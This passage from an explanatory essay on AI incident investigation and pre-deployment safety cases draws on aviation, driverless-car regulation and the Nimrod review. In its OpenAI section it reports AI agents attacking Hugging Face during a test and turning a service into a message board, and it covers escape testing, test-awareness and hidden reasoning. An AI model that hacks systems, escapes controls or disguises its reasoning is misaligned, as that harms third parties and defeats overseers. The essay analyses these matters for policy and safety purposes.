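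Aviation has a long-running safe harbour for individuals. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a system run by NASA can usually avoid an FAA penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. An AI company may worry more about lawsuits and bad publicity, which a regulator can't shield it from.

A good safe harbour for AI would reduce official penalties for companies that report promptly and honestly, and perhaps keep the report itself out of court. It shouldn't cover the underlying facts, so Hugging Face should still be able to obtain the logs and claim compensation. A company that lies should lose the protection. Cruise's fines for its incomplete reports and false statement are a reasonable model for this.

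Australia may take a tougher approach after the Medicare breach. Its government has accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review and will set up an AI safety regulator, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. It will also consider mandatory reporting, independent assessments of models, and a new offence that could apply to developers who fail to take reasonable precautions and whose models do harm. Such an offence might make developers more careful, but it would also give their lawyers a strong reason to advise silence after an incident.

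### Secrets, staff and changing models

An investigator that held copies of a model's weights or details of unpatched security flaws would be a target for spies and criminals, so it could examine the most sensitive material on the developer's premises and publish only its findings. The NTSB treats cockpit voice recordings similarly. Federal law prevents it from releasing the audio, but it can publish the relevant parts of the transcript. Unlike in the Hugging Face review, the investigator, not the company, would decide what to leave out of the report.

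Expertise is scarcer. The NTSB's budget request for 2026 was $145 million for 445 full-time staff, according to the NTSB (2025), and that covers every kind of transport. OpenAI has spent more than $500,000 a day on searching its own records. At that rate, the NTSB's whole budget would last

$145,000,000 ÷ $500,000 = 290 days.

A public investigator probably couldn't pay for such searches, but it could order the developer to run them and then check samples of the results. It could also borrow experts from METR or from rival developers, as the NTSB borrows engineers from the parties to its investigations. Rivals would have a commercial interest in the result, so the investigator would need to control what they saw and check their conclusions.

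An AI company could also replace its models more than once during an inquiry as long as the NTSB's investigation of the Tempe crash, which took about 20 months. Preserving the original model solves only part of this problem, because other companies need the lessons before they make the same mistake. METR's idea of a narrower first review would help. The full investigation would still be worth finishing after the company retired the model, since the company may use the same training methods for its successor. Investigators could give the successor the same test to see whether it behaved better.

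## Proving a system safe before it is used

Investigators start work only after something has gone wrong. In aviation, nuclear power and some other dangerous industries, companies must also argue beforehand that a system is safe enough to use. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted rules that apply this approach to driverless cars.

### The UN rules for driverless cars

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations in Geneva adopted the rules for self-driving cars on 24 June. It held two votes because the rules belong to two international agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement supported them unanimously, and a car approved in one of those countries can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada are not in that agreement. They were among 13 countries that added the same rules to a 1998 agreement, under which countries do not recognize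 each other's approvals, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

The version under the 1958 agreement was probably not yet in force at the end of November 2026. A UN official told the news agency AFP he expected it to take effect in January 2027, but WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about a month after the vote. January is more likely, because the 1958 agreement gives its members six months to object. Countries in the 1998 agreement still have to put the rules into their own law.

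According to WAM and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a manufacturer has to provide:

- a safety case showing that the system can do all the driving without unreasonable risk, at least as well as a competent human driver
- a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling hazards throughout the system's life, which auditors examine
- results from simulators, test tracks and real roads, with evidence that the simulators are realistic enough to trust
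- a recorder in each car that stores safety-relevant data and keeps it available for oversight
- continuous monitoring of the cars in use, and reports on how they perform.

Countries in the 1958 agreement approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. Their authorities therefore have to check the company's procedures and decide whether its safety case is convincing. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator intervenes afterwards. Adopting the UN text there wouldn't by itself require any official to read a safety case in advance.

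The authorities will have few fixed pass marks to go by. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the group that drafted the rules, said in March that the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. This approach has good reasons behind it. No test track can reproduce every situation on the road, and a company can design a product to do well on a fixed test, as Volkswagen did with diesel engines that detected an emissions test and ran more cleanly during it. But the authorities now have to judge an argument that the manufacturer wrote, which is harder than reading a test score.

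The drafters also had to decide which situations a car must handle. The draft described the behaviour of animals in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. In May an expert from a group called Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, and others asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The drafters put off the decision. Such decisions matter because situations left off the list don't get tested. Uber's software in Tempe made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

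The FIA, which represents motoring clubs as well as motor sport, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but called them a beginning rather than the "definitive validation" of the technology. The recorder should at least prevent disputes like the one in Key Largo over whether crash data existed.

### Claim, argument and evidence

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a way to argue that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. It consists of claims about the system, evidence such as test results, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Without the arguments, a regulator would have test results but could not tell what each was supposed to prove.

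The company first has to define the system it claims is safe. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that engineers draw a boundary around the parts they count as the system, usually those they control. If they draw it too narrowly, some of the risks they are responsible for go unaddressed, and if they draw it too widely, they have to answer for things they can't control. They also specify the conditions in which the system will operate, because no system is safe in all conditions.

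Suppose an online marketplace uses software to approve refunds, about a million a day, and pays them immediately (the company and its figures are invented). The system consists of the refund software, a separate program called the gate that passes payments to the bank, and the log. The bank and the customers are outside the boundary. The gate allows at most 40 refunds a second, and the company is willing to lose £100,000 to a malfunction. Its safety case might begin like this:

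| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No refund is larger than £50 | The gate rejects larger payments, and the refund software can't reach the bank any other way | Attempts to send larger refunds, and the bank's list of the accounts and passwords it accepts |
| The system stops before it loses £100,000 | It can pay out at most £2,000 a second, which allows 50 seconds, and the gate shuts after 10 seconds of unusually fast payments | Unannounced drills that measure how long the gate takes to shut |
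| The log survives a failure | The gate sends a payment only after a separate storage service confirms that it has saved the entry | A test in which engineers cut the power at a busy time and compare the log with the bank's records |

A good reviewer would try to disprove each of these claims. The first fails if an old password still lets the refund software pay customers directly, a mistake much like the one with the access token at PocketOS. The third fails if one administrator's account controls both the marketplace's servers and the storage service, because whatever wrecks the servers could also wipe the storage.

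The second claim has a worse problem, because the gate would not detect refunds paid to the wrong people at the software's ordinary speed of about 12 a second. At £50 each, the company would lose £100,000 in under three minutes. It could repair the case by having the gate match every refund with a returned parcel and shut once the unmatched refunds reach £20,000. Even at top speed, reaching that limit would take 10 seconds, leaving another 40 to shut the system down.

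The main benefit of writing a safety case is finding gaps like this before launch. But this safety case covers only the company's losses. It contains no claim that the software treats customers correctly, so it would not help somebody wrongly refused a refund.

### What a clean test record proves

The marketplace might also claim that its software hardly ever pays the wrong person, and support this with a long run of tests in which that never happened. Such a run can show that the failure rate is probably below some limit, but not that it is zero.

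If the software fails with probability p on each decision, and the decisions are independent, the chance of n decisions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. To show that it is below one in a million, the company needs about three million clean trials. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, and the company needs about 4.7 million trials.

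At a million decisions a day, a failure rate of one in a million still allows an average of one failure a day, and the three million trials take only three days of normal business. In general, to show that a system averages less than one failure in a given period, a company has to run it for three such periods without a failure. To show a rate of less than one failure a year, the marketplace would need three years without a failure.

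How long it takes to prove driverless cars safe depends on how far they drive. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill people no more often than American drivers do. At the time, no test fleet could have done this in a reasonable time. By the end of 2025, China and the United States together had about 8,000 robotaxis, according to International Energy Agency figures reported in The Korea Herald. Assuming each drives 150 miles a day, they would cover 275 million miles in under eight months. But several companies run these cars with different software, so no company can count all the miles as evidence for its own software.

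Software updates create a similar problem. Strictly, a clean record is evidence only about the version that produced it. If the marketplace updates its software every two weeks, no version runs for more than 14 clean days, which shows only that it fails less than about once every five days. Some of the old evidence surely still applies when the change is small. But the company has to explain why, and small changes can have surprising effects, as Knight found after it moved a share counter.

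The formula also assumes that trials are independent, but errors often come in groups. Suppose the marketplace's refund requests arrive in batches of 1,000, and the software gets each batch either all right or all wrong. This could happen when a courier's system fails and gives many parcels the same wrong status. Three million clean decisions then amount to only 3,000 independent trials, and the bound is one bad batch in 1,000. The marketplace handles 1,000 batches a day, so it could still expect up to one bad batch daily, which would cost £50,000 at £50 per refund.

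Companies can run millions of trials cheaply in a simulator, but these are evidence of safety only to the extent that the simulator resembles the real world. The UN rules therefore require evidence about the simulators themselves. For the same reason, a safety case for a very fast system should depend as little as possible on the software being right. The marketplace can test its gate thoroughly because the gate does one simple thing, and the gate keeps working even when the refund software is wrong in a way nobody foresaw.

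### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had largely finished a safety case for the Nimrod two years earlier.

The British government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the loss of the aircraft. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that fuel had probably leaked or overflowed and reached a very hot pipe. The danger had existed for decades, and he found that a careful safety case would have exposed it and prevented the loss.

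Nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to document what they already believed. BAE Systems left open about 40 percent of the hazards it had listed and left about 30 percent unclassified. It didn't make this clear to the Ministry of Defence when it handed over the work as complete. QinetiQ, which the ministry had hired as an independent adviser, approved the safety case without reading BAE Systems' reports.

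The failure of the Nimrod safety case is stronger evidence against relying on documents than Knight's faulty certificate, which merely omitted the danger, because experts spent years on the safety case and its purpose was to identify such dangers. The finished document probably made matters worse, because anyone who worried about a fuel leak could be told that specialists had already assessed the hazards.

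Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them much shorter, having the people who operate the aircraft do more of the work, and calling them "risk cases", so that the writers would look for dangers instead of setting out to prove there were none. He also named ten people he considered at fault, which gave later writers a personal reason to take more care.

### Audits that check procedures

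Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, described the general problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors are usually outsiders with limited time, and the quality of the work itself is often hard to measure, so it is much easier to check whether an organisation has a system for controlling its work. Organisations respond by producing the records auditors like to see, and they can pass their audits every year without anyone learning whether a hospital treats its patients properly or an aircraft is safe to fly.

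The UN rules are open to this criticism, particularly where they require an audit of the manufacturer's safety management system. An auditor can confirm that a carmaker holds a monthly hazard meeting and keeps minutes, but learns little from this about whether the car will brake for a child. Checking that the meetings took place is also much quicker than understanding the braking software.

Defenders of safety cases reply that an independent challenger can prevent this. The challenger reads the evidence behind the argument, looks for ways each claim could be false, and can refuse approval. At the marketplace, the challenger would ask for the password list and shut the system off during a drill.

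The reply is right that challenge would help, but the Nimrod case shows how easily it can become a formality. QinetiQ was formally independent, but it was working for a customer who wanted the job finished. A regulator could test its reviewers by deliberately planting errors for them to find, as an insurer could with its doctors.

Monitoring after launch answers Power better because it measures performance. A safety case contains predictions, such as that the cars will need to brake hard no more than once in 10,000 miles. If reports from the road show that they brake hard five times as often, something in the case is wrong, even if the company runs its meetings well. The manufacturer still collects and reports these figures, so the authority needs to compare them with police records and insurance claims.

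### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Researchers have proposed safety cases for the most advanced AI models since at least 2024. That year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. OpenAI took up the idea after its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Most of those agents ran on a model that had not yet been deployed.

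OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grading program rewards the attempts that succeed. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

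OpenAI's guidelines would require a developer to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set levels at which training must stop. The developer would store transcripts so that nobody could alter them, and would hide the model's reasoning from grading programs in case the model learned to disguise it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

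Several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would each be able to veto a training run. The executives in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically. That rule might have helped Knight, but it wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's test in June, because staff did respond to the alert.

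These measures require substantial resources. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. By 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer can make in a safety case. The developer can argue that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model can be trusted not to cause one, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers consider it safe. OpenAI would find it hard to argue incapability for models as skilled at hacking as those that broke into Hugging Face. It also said in *Managing frontier AI risk*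 (2026) that it couldn't yet fully rely on alignment, so it depended heavily on security and isolation during training. OpenAI would therefore have to rely mainly on the argument from controls.

OpenAI tests those controls by having its strongest models try to break out. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 such attempts all fail. The 95 percent upper bound on the escape rate is then 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 300 escapes over a million training tasks. That bound also assumes the attempts are independent, but agents that can exchange messages can share a method that works. Training continually changes the model, so the evidence always comes from an earlier version than the one it is supposed to cover.

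The AI commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, called the proposal a good list that would put the company far ahead of current practice. He doubted that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempted escape as an incident even if the controls stopped it, and to give vetoes to the board and some technical staff. A board veto would help, because everyone who has a veto now reports, directly or indirectly, to executives who want the next model finished, and none of them is the kind of outside challenger who could answer Power's criticism.

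Outside auditors might not be enough. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a system in which a company must halt development if third-party auditors find its argument for deploying a model unconvincing. He gives two main objections:

- Deployment is not the only danger. Somebody could steal a company's research even if it never released a dangerous model, and a company that waits until it is close to the danger may be unable to stop in time.
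- Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. The auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement under great commercial pressure, and would probably end up approving dangerous models.

OpenAI's proposal partly meets the first objection because it applies during training. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also says that risks are now emerging during development. The second objection is more serious, and Long gives it some support, arguing that engineers who apply their usual methods to advanced AI immediately run into unsolved scientific problems. Even the system's boundary is hard to draw. For its July test, OpenAI would have had to include the service that the agents turned into a message board.

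A safety case that convinces no one is still useful if the company then has to stop, but Westover fears it won't have to. On 30 November, the day he published his criticism, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits under which developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. It cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its own pause in September as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested setting common benchmarks based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Such benchmarks could help determine when a developer must produce a safety case, but someone would still have to judge whether the case was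 adequate.
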